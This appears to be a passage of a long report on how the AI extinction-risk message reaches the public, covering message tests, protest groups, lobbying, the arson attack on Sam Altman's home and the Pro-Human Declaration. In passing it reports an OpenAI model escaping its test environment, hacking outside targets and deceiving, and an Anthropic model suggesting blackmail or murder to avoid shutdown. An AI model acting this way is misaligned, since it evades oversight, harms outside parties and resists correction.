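Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers, one of which is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they may dismiss the message that reminded them. If they do, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would lose their attention immediately after attracting it.

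People also misjudge exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months will guess 4 times and 10 times. A scenario in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate therefore feels unrealistic, even to people who accept each step.

The last barrier is that people can't relate the risk to themselves. They engage with and remember information better when it connects to their own lives. No one has experienced anything like an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine a child in trouble.

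The authors admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They infer this from research on other subjects, and the inference has gaps. Misjudging exponential growth, for example, should make people underestimate how soon AI will take their jobs, yet jobs were the strongest theme. The authors also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although it was about mass death. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This answer is consistent with the barrier about personal experience, but it weakens the case for the one about death, because few films can have reminded their viewers of death more forcefully.

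*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* misreports the last barrier as the lack of a victim whom the audience could rescue. That is a different idea, though it has some support of its own. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment that compared stories about AI harms. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was set in a hypothetical future, whereas the others came from news reports. A future disaster can apparently hold people's attention when it happens to a particular person, but it is difficult to focus on one person in a story about human extinction.

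Some people accept the extinction argument when they hear it at length. On March 11, 2026, MIRI's Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

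Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

This audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%. When researchers asked AI scientists a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present. There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. People who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so there was little room for an increase, and 96% agreed afterwards.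 The survey did not ask anyone to act, and it did not check whether the change lasted.

Even so, at least a few newcomers at the Harvard event engaged with the existential message within an hour. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the barriers, in which Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message.

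The obstacle may simply be that people don't believe the story. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round the firm replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and practised deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed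 plausible.

Engagious calls the effect sizable but publishes no scores or number of participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction, and presumably used different participants in each round. A randomised trial would have to confirm the result. If it holds, extinction messages did poorly in earlier tests partly because they lacked examples, and they could do better as incidents accumulate.

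AI ethics critics object that extinction messages draw attention away from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, counts this as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but adds that institutions could still be. Governments have limited staff and money, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view. Hoes and Gilardi's finding is about concern, so it is compatible with Social Change Lab's low score for willingness to act.

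### Why worry and action rank harms differently

Job loss is the clearest case of a worry that leads to little action. It is among the most common fears about AI and won the American message test, but it scored only 58 in the British trial, where participants had to say what they would do. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which may explain the gap between worry and action.

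How much people worry about a harm depends mostly on how bad and how likely it seems. To act, they also need somebody to hold responsible, a specific demand and some hope of success. A proposed data centre offers all three, since it has an owner, a site and a council that can refuse permission. A worker who fears that software will replace her in five years has no specific decision to oppose yet. Someone who fears superintelligence would have to influence several companies and at least two governments.

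Research on climate change supports the point about hope. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Others also watched a short fictional story in which citizens' campaigning helped to bring the law about. The facts alone barely strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary) and did not increase activism. The story raised that belief by 0.5 standard deviations, donations to lobbying organisations by 19%, and the number of people looking up climate marches by 54%. Showing that citizens can succeed seems to have moved people to act, and an extinction message that describes only the danger leaves that out.

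A similar gap exists at an earlier step, between believing in a danger and worrying about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who thinks extinction is moderately likely within 50 years ought to worry about AI a lot. In the Rethink Priorities survey, fewer than 10% worried a lot, less than half the share who thought extinction was at least moderately likely in that period. Those people weren't necessarily inconsistent, because it is normal to give little daily thought to something that may be decades away and that one cannot influence.

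Most people who say they will act do not follow through. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation. When they were given a link to sign publicly at the end of the survey, about 3% of the sample did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

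The same study tested messages about the economy. Participants read either nothing or a fictitious politician's statement, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. It raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered that willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Only these two statements, which a campaign against AI companies would not use, support Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The pessimistic statement's lack of a significant effect on willingness to sign is more discouraging for such a campaign, because the statement did increase support for intervention.

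When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. A campaign might do better than a single reading because it repeats its message.

The study predates most of the backlash against AI, and more people might sign now. In Social Change Lab's trial, over a quarter did. But the LessWrong post doesn't describe how they signed, and a petition inside a survey takes much less effort to sign than one on another website. Nadel had warned before the trial began that messages that work in controlled settings might not translate into real mobilisation.

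### From near-term harms to limits on superintelligence

Campaigners who act on these results would recruit people through concerns about data centres, children or jobs. No study has tested whether those recruits would later support limits on superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues present an argument, mainly about laws, but do not test it. They suggest that a scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks, so parents who want safer chatbots would not need to think about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security.

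They call the pathway contingent and describe how it could fail. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. Audits and testing pose a further problem for anyone who wants a halt. These measures help check a powerful system but don't stop a company from building one, and a public that has won them may feel that the problem is solved.

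The Engagious research comes closest to testing whether people themselves make the step, because its script moved from present problems to the escaped model, then to catastrophe, and finally to regulation. Conservatives who heard the whole script were grudgingly willing to accept government rules, and liberals were receptive too. But participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports, an emergency off switch and more local say over data centres, and none of them would prevent a company from building superintelligence. Participants also heard a prepared argument in a single sitting. A person who joins a campaign against a data centre may never hear the rest of the argument, and may leave when the campaign wins.

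Researchers could test the step directly by recruiting some people with a message about a near-term harm and others with one about extinction, keeping in touch with both groups for several months, and then inviting everyone to sign a petition for a halt to superintelligence. They would compare the number of signatures per thousand people approached, because the message that recruits fewer people could still produce more signatures. If 100 in every thousand join over data centres and 10% of them sign, the result is 10 signatures, whereas if only 20 join over extinction but 80% of them sign, the result is 16. Nadel budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for experiments in two countries, so even a longer study should be affordable for the organisations now choosing between these messages.

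## Protest groups that campaign on extinction

A few small groups campaign mainly on the extinction message, although it came last in both studies that compared it with other harms. By the highest count, their largest protest drew around 1,000 people. That is a small turnout for a mass cause, but recent marches about more immediate harms have not been visibly bigger, and many legislators have publicly supported the extinction warning.

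### What the groups want and how they recruit

PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic control. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes the group's British director, Joseph Miller, who says a pause is easier to ask for than what climate campaigners want, because nobody has to use less energy. The public would indeed give up little, but AI companies would have to give up the product their investors are paying for.

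PauseAI's American branch accepts people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, calls the group a big tent and says it absolutely must avoid becoming partisan the way climate change did. A parent worried about chatbots can join only if they support a pause from the start. This condition protects the group's original demand, though it probably keeps out people who only want safer chatbots.

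The group has also struggled to get its own supporters to attend protests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on a podcast that its protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Police have arrested its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

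Michaël Trazzi, who organised the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, chose to pressure companies directly. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, while a handful of others did the same in the Bay Area and India. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it. He told Transformer that to pressure a company, you have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

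Stop the AI Race asks the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too. This demand is complicated to put on a placard, but a company can't refuse it on the grounds that stopping alone would give the lead to somebody less careful, because it wouldn't have to stop until its rivals agreed to as well. In Grace's model of the arms race, each side does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, and a conditional promise can change that expectation.

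### How many people come

AI protests in London have grown. PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, consisted of Miller and one other person. Roughly 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026. On November 21, PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally yet. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only "hundreds" at a PauseAI march in London that weekend, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, so the true figure may be lower.

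The number of supporters has grown much faster than the marches. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September 2026, after seeing news stories about AI agents hacking companies and a warning about extinction from inside the industry. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Foot's article gives the timeframe as the end of the decade, which is much sooner.

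Miller said the message had suddenly clicked. The surge fits Engagious's dial tests, in which future risks seemed more plausible to people who had heard about a real incident. The surge is also the best evidence so far that the extinction message can recruit large numbers of people. But the hacking stories and the warning appeared at about the same time, so it is hard to know which persuaded people to sign up.

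Few of these new supporters have marched. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so even if the November rally drew 1,000 people and all of them had joined in September, at most 5% of the new supporters came. Many presumably live far from London, but the drop from joining to marching is similar to the one Battiston and colleagues found between promising to sign a petition and signing it.

Protests in San Francisco have not grown in the same way. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. They were mostly men and nearly all white, and some of their signs would have puzzled passers-by, such as one cursing the companies' GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Hunter (2026) photographed a much larger march behind a "Stop the AI Race" banner on July 11 for *Hundreds protest at Open AI,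 Anthropic offices in San Francisco*. But in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted only about two dozen protesters at a rally in September.

The July march was on a Saturday and the September rally was on a Thursday morning, which may explain much of the difference. In November, more than 100 people gathered at Anthropic during its stock market debut, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

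Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer in the spring that conversations about extinction among rich tech workers would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expected jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw more people. Hundreds came in July anyway, and so far the other subjects have not clearly drawn more people in the same cities.

On October 20, a new organisation called Irreplaceable led a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions had founded it in August to express public anger about AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that about two dozen people came to the protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs about Big Tech and the water that data centres use. An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke. Irreplaceable reached far more places than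 the extinction groups have, but its San Francisco crowd was no larger than the ones those groups draw on a working day.

A closer comparison comes from London, where Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug marched from the BBC to Downing Street on Saturday, December 5, two weeks after PauseAI's rally. Anadolu Ajansı describes the same route for PauseAI. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to protest against surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but did not mention extinction. Mills reports that hundreds came, so the march about more immediate harms was probably no bigger than the one about extinction. However, PauseAI could call on its September recruits, and both counts are rough.

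The groups' focus on extinction may therefore explain less of the low turnout than the fact that hardly anyone names AI as the country's most important problem. A campaign that switched to data centres or jobs would still have to persuade people to spend a Saturday protesting.

### Why legislators are easier to persuade

ControlAI, a British non-profit, took the warning to legislators instead. More than 100 British parliamentarians have publicly backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

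Gaining 100 supporters in Parliament required far fewer people than a large march would. The two houses have about 1,400 members, so 100 is roughly 7% of them. The same share of Londoners would be more than 600,000 people. A small organisation can also write to every member and meet those who reply, which it couldn't do with every Londoner.

A meeting also suits the extinction message. The argument has several steps, and a listener who doubts one of them can object and get an answer. The Harvard audience that moved towards Soares's view had about an hour with him, while a passer-by sees a protest placard for a few seconds. Legislators also need less of a personal connection to the danger, since thinking about threats to the country is part of their job. And they have a clear way to act, since they can add their names to a statement in minutes, with little political risk because the public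 strongly favours safety rules.

A legislator's signature is weaker evidence of commitment than a day spent marching. ControlAI publicises the legislators who agree, so its total doesn't show how many heard the case and said no. Those who signed have also backed something milder than the pause that PauseAI's marchers want. Legislators might accept the extinction argument and still prefer regulation to a halt, as most voters do when pollsters offer both.

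Officials seem to listen to warnings from people who build AI. On the day of a PauseAI protest at Downing Street in September, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of AI. Foot reports that she promised to work with international partners, but she announced no new law.

Without public pressure, later governments can easily drop what officials have agreed to. Transformer gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to be more open about their systems. Safety advocates saw it as a success for quiet persuasion, but President Trump rescinded it.

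### Advertising, video creators and local organisers

Some organisations have tried to reach people who would never go to a protest, and most of them talk less about extinction when they do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Those states have about 30 million residents, so the campaign would spend about 25 cents per resident if it used its whole budget there.

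The adverts praise the hands that built America and say that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, accuses Silicon Valley corporations of making technology to replace people. The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The campaign focuses on jobs and children, which did best in the message tests, and names a culprit. But here FLI asks for "common-sense safety standards". Someone persuaded by the adverts has agreed to regulation, and may never learn that FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence.

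Other groups pay or train people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen video creators, including one who had recently switched from making videos about books. During the programme, 60% of their content had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. FLI has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

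ControlAI's results show why paying other creators is attractive. The 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total when the Inquirer reported on them. One video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow received 1.8 million.

But many of those viewers came for a creator they already liked, and nobody has shown how many then did anything about AI. The creators do not always believe the message either. Hank Green, SciShow's host, told the Inquirer he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, has dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda paid for with "dark money". The accusation of astroturfing, or passing off a campaign paid for by a few as a spontaneous popular one, is weaker when creators disclose who paid.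 Even then, only the audience's response could be evidence of popular demand, because the video itself is evidence of what donors want.

Competition for views also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title would have formed a different idea of the experiment.

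Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 presidential election. The group says its long-term aim is an international agreement that bans developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. In August, Gates handed leadership to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, because the work had come to require running a grassroots organisation for several years.

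Humans in Control's paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. As a hypothetical example, if ten staff each trained five leaders and each leader recruited five people, they would have 250 recruits, or 125 if half the leaders lost interest before recruiting anyone. The method depends on volunteers staying and taking responsibility, and the group says it is too early to know whether they will. It planned its first national day of action for November 14, with volunteers giving talks on AI risk in towns across the country.

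The group concentrates on states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who have not yet settled their views. It talks about jobs, scams and child safety and tries to connect them to loss of control over AI. It lists ways this could fail, including that people may care about present harms "without wanting to organize around" larger ones. Timing is also a difficulty, because even if the plan works, the new president would not act until early 2029, and some people who joined PauseAI in September had just heard that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

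### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Critics also accuse these groups of driving people to violence. At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards.

The allegations against him were still unproven when he appeared in court in July. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the FBI alleges that he is the person security cameras recorded throwing the bomb. The FBI also alleges that he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they recovered kerosene and incendiary devices. Courthouse News reports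 that federal prosecutors believe he travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

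At the July 8 hearing, the court heard that he has a mental health diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for it at that point. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, which would decide only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, so in July no court had yet ruled on what he did or why.

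It was also unclear whether he had acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a young woman they thought might have been involved, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

Within two days of the firebomb, police arrested two more people, aged 23 and 25, for shooting at Altman's home, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and their motive is unknown.

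Moreno-Gama is linked to the extinction message by things he apparently wrote. He reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat on Discord over about two years. His username, "Butlerian Jihadist", refers to a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. A Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

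Much of the online reaction was approving. On Reddit, people joked about the attack, and some Instagram users, many under their real names, asked where they could contribute to a bail fund. Transformer compares this with the admiration for Luigi Mangione, accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024. AI safety advocates, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack, so the approval seems to have come mostly from people outside the movement, who may resent powerful executives without expecting extinction. But social media comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and people who joked about the attack did not necessarily want another.

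### Whether the message radicalises people

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the firebomb on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The reasoning behind this charge is that a young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone might conclude that violence is the lesser evil, because killing one person to stop it would appear to save billions of lives.

Even for someone certain of the danger, it does not follow that attacking AI executives is justified. Several companies are building advanced AI, and they would continue without any one executive. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a halt, and attacks would probably make governments less willing to listen to people asking for one. But a message that reaches millions will also reach a few people who don't consider these consequences, or who are too ill to.

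Lehane's company has an interest in discrediting its critics, and Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Jasmine Sun, who has no such interest, makes the charge more carefully in *AI populism's warning shots*. She writes that AI safety content is not to blame for the violence, but that people should expect violence to result from it, especially from the more inflammatory rhetoric.

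The Substack account gives some support to her distinction. Sun quotes a post that called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". The post gives readers somebody to be angry at, and anger predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. The language most likely to bring people to a march may therefore also be the most likely to encourage an attack. Issues other than extinction can also provoke violence. Days before the firebomb, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councilman and left a note opposing data centres.

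The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement, had already dealt with language like this. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said the right response to the AI race was for people to go to the country's AI labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut down. Moreno-Gama allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, but no evidence has emerged that he ever heard Sherman.

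Defenders of organising reply that frightened and angry people need something peaceful to do. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. An organised group can also set rules, as PauseAI does, and notice when a member starts to talk about violence.

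The comparison with climate protest is reassuring but imperfect. Climate damage builds up over decades as billions of people burn fossil fuels, so no single executive seems about to end the world. But a handful of well-known people run the leading AI companies, and campaigners say the danger could be only a few years away.

Belonging to a group doesn't always prevent threats. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, according to Transformer. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence afterwards. Moreno-Gama's case is a weaker test of whether organising prevents violence, because occasional posts in a public chat room involve little of the responsibility or personal contact that organisers say keeps people peaceful.

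Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who studies how radical members affect a movement, says that such members can help by drawing attention to the cause, but that violence can tarnish everyone in it. The September surge suggests that PauseAI's recruitment did not collapse after the April attack. It might have grown faster without the attack, though, and the hacking incidents may have hidden any damage.

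If prosecutors prove their case, they will show that someone who had read and repeated the extinction message was capable of attacking an AI executive, but not how often that happens. Millions of people have encountered the message and harmed nobody. To learn whether it raises the risk of violence, researchers would need to compare people who have encountered it with similar people who haven't. A trial might establish what Moreno-Gama believed that night, but it is much less likely to establish whether, if he had never read about extinction, he would have stayed at home or found another cause and target.

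## The Pro-Human Declaration and the left-right coalition

Since October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has persuaded Trump allies, progressives, trade unions and evangelical leaders to sign in support of a ban on superintelligence, though they agree on little else in politics. They want the ban for different reasons, and two progressives proposed the bill that would impose one.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

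The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began with the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the project also has "strong public buy-in".

Prince Harry, Meghan, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, which ranks them above the signatories of the center's own 2023 statement on extinction. More than 71,000 people have signed, 5,000 of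 them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The sentence gives no reason for the ban. A short introduction lists several, including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security, with extinction last. So people could sign without believing AI might kill everyone.

The two conditions also suit people with different worries. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, someone who feared only extinction would have little reason left to object. A union official who expects it to replace her members would have more reason than before, because companies could then put it to work, and the second condition would let her keep objecting. If instead the public came to want superintelligence for the medicines it might invent, the ban would still hold until scientists agreed that it was safe.

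But the Statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met. Some people would read the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI scientists, a 5% chance of extinction, as a consensus that AI is fairly safe, and others would call that risk intolerable. Public buy-in could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, in one country or in all of them.

### The meeting in New Orleans

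FLI then set out to write a fuller set of demands. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, invited people to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people arriving at a Marriott hotel without knowing who else was coming. It dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the organisers' page for participants, gives January 26–28.

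That page lists staff from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also lists several people from the older AI safety movement, including Nate Soares, Katja Grace and Holly Elmore.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry to help draft the declaration. In 2017 it drew up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that FLI left companies out deliberately this time, because she had watched corporate interests come to dominate other meetings about AI. Excluding them also made the declaration easier to present as a public answer to the companies. People from the industry could still sign it, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has done so.

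The participants agreed quickly, and 94% of them approved even the least popular position in the final text. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who now works at the advocacy group Humans First, was surprised. He compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their party. The result is less surprising given that FLI chose people who were already worried about AI and asked them about broad principles, such as human control, that few of them would vote against.

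### What the signatories endorsed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on March 4, contains 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding companies accountable. Some principles address loss of control by calling for an off switch for powerful systems and a rule against AI designed to improve itself autonomously. Others address more immediate concerns. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects on mental health before release and label realistic AI-generated content, and they could not expect government bailouts.

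One of the 33 principles, "No Superintelligence Race", would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that "it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

This differs by one word from the October Statement, which requires agreement that development *will* be safe. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory can build a controllable superintelligence but doubt that the companies racing to build one will be careful enough. That would satisfy the declaration's scientific condition but not the Statement's. Most people who signed both probably didn't notice that they had endorsed two different tests.

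FLI wrote the preamble itself. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions, which would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". It lists dangers to prosperity, privacy, democracy, childhood and faith, but doesn't mention extinction. FLI was set up to steer technology away from extreme risks, so it probably left extinction out on purpose. That would fit the message tests, in which extinction came last.

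*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names the best-known supporters, including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and several religious groups signed as organisations.

The declaration now has 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, but the number of organisations is a poor measure of its strength. The list of organisations that FLI published alongside its polling includes at least a dozen names twice, as well as a photography business and a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence. The count gives the AFT, a national union, the same weight as either of them. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor the ACLU is on that list, although the New Orleans page included staff from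 both.

Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, and some added reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO labour federation, published its own statement with eight policies. These include stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, but none concerns superintelligence.

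Ordinary people can't sign the declaration as they could the Statement. The website invites endorsements from organisations and "prominent individuals" and offers everyone else a mailing list. That is odd for a text that FLI's Anthony Aguirre called a "North Star" for a movement of ordinary Americans.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used a poll to show public support instead. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20. Given a choice between two visions for AI, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose the one with humans in charge and companies held accountable. Of all respondents, 69% agreed with the superintelligence ban and 9% disagreed. This was the lowest agreement FLI reported for any individual principle, compared with 83% for an off switch. Many might also abandon the ban if offered a milder policy, as respondents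 did in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

### What Sanders and Bannon asked for

FLI brought the coalition together in public on September 15, 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. AI risk was already in the news. Wright (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to Join Forces With Steve Bannon and Anthropic Researcher* that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The weekend before the assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the leading labs to slow down together, and Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea.

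*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. The announced speakers included Coxon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, AFT president Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

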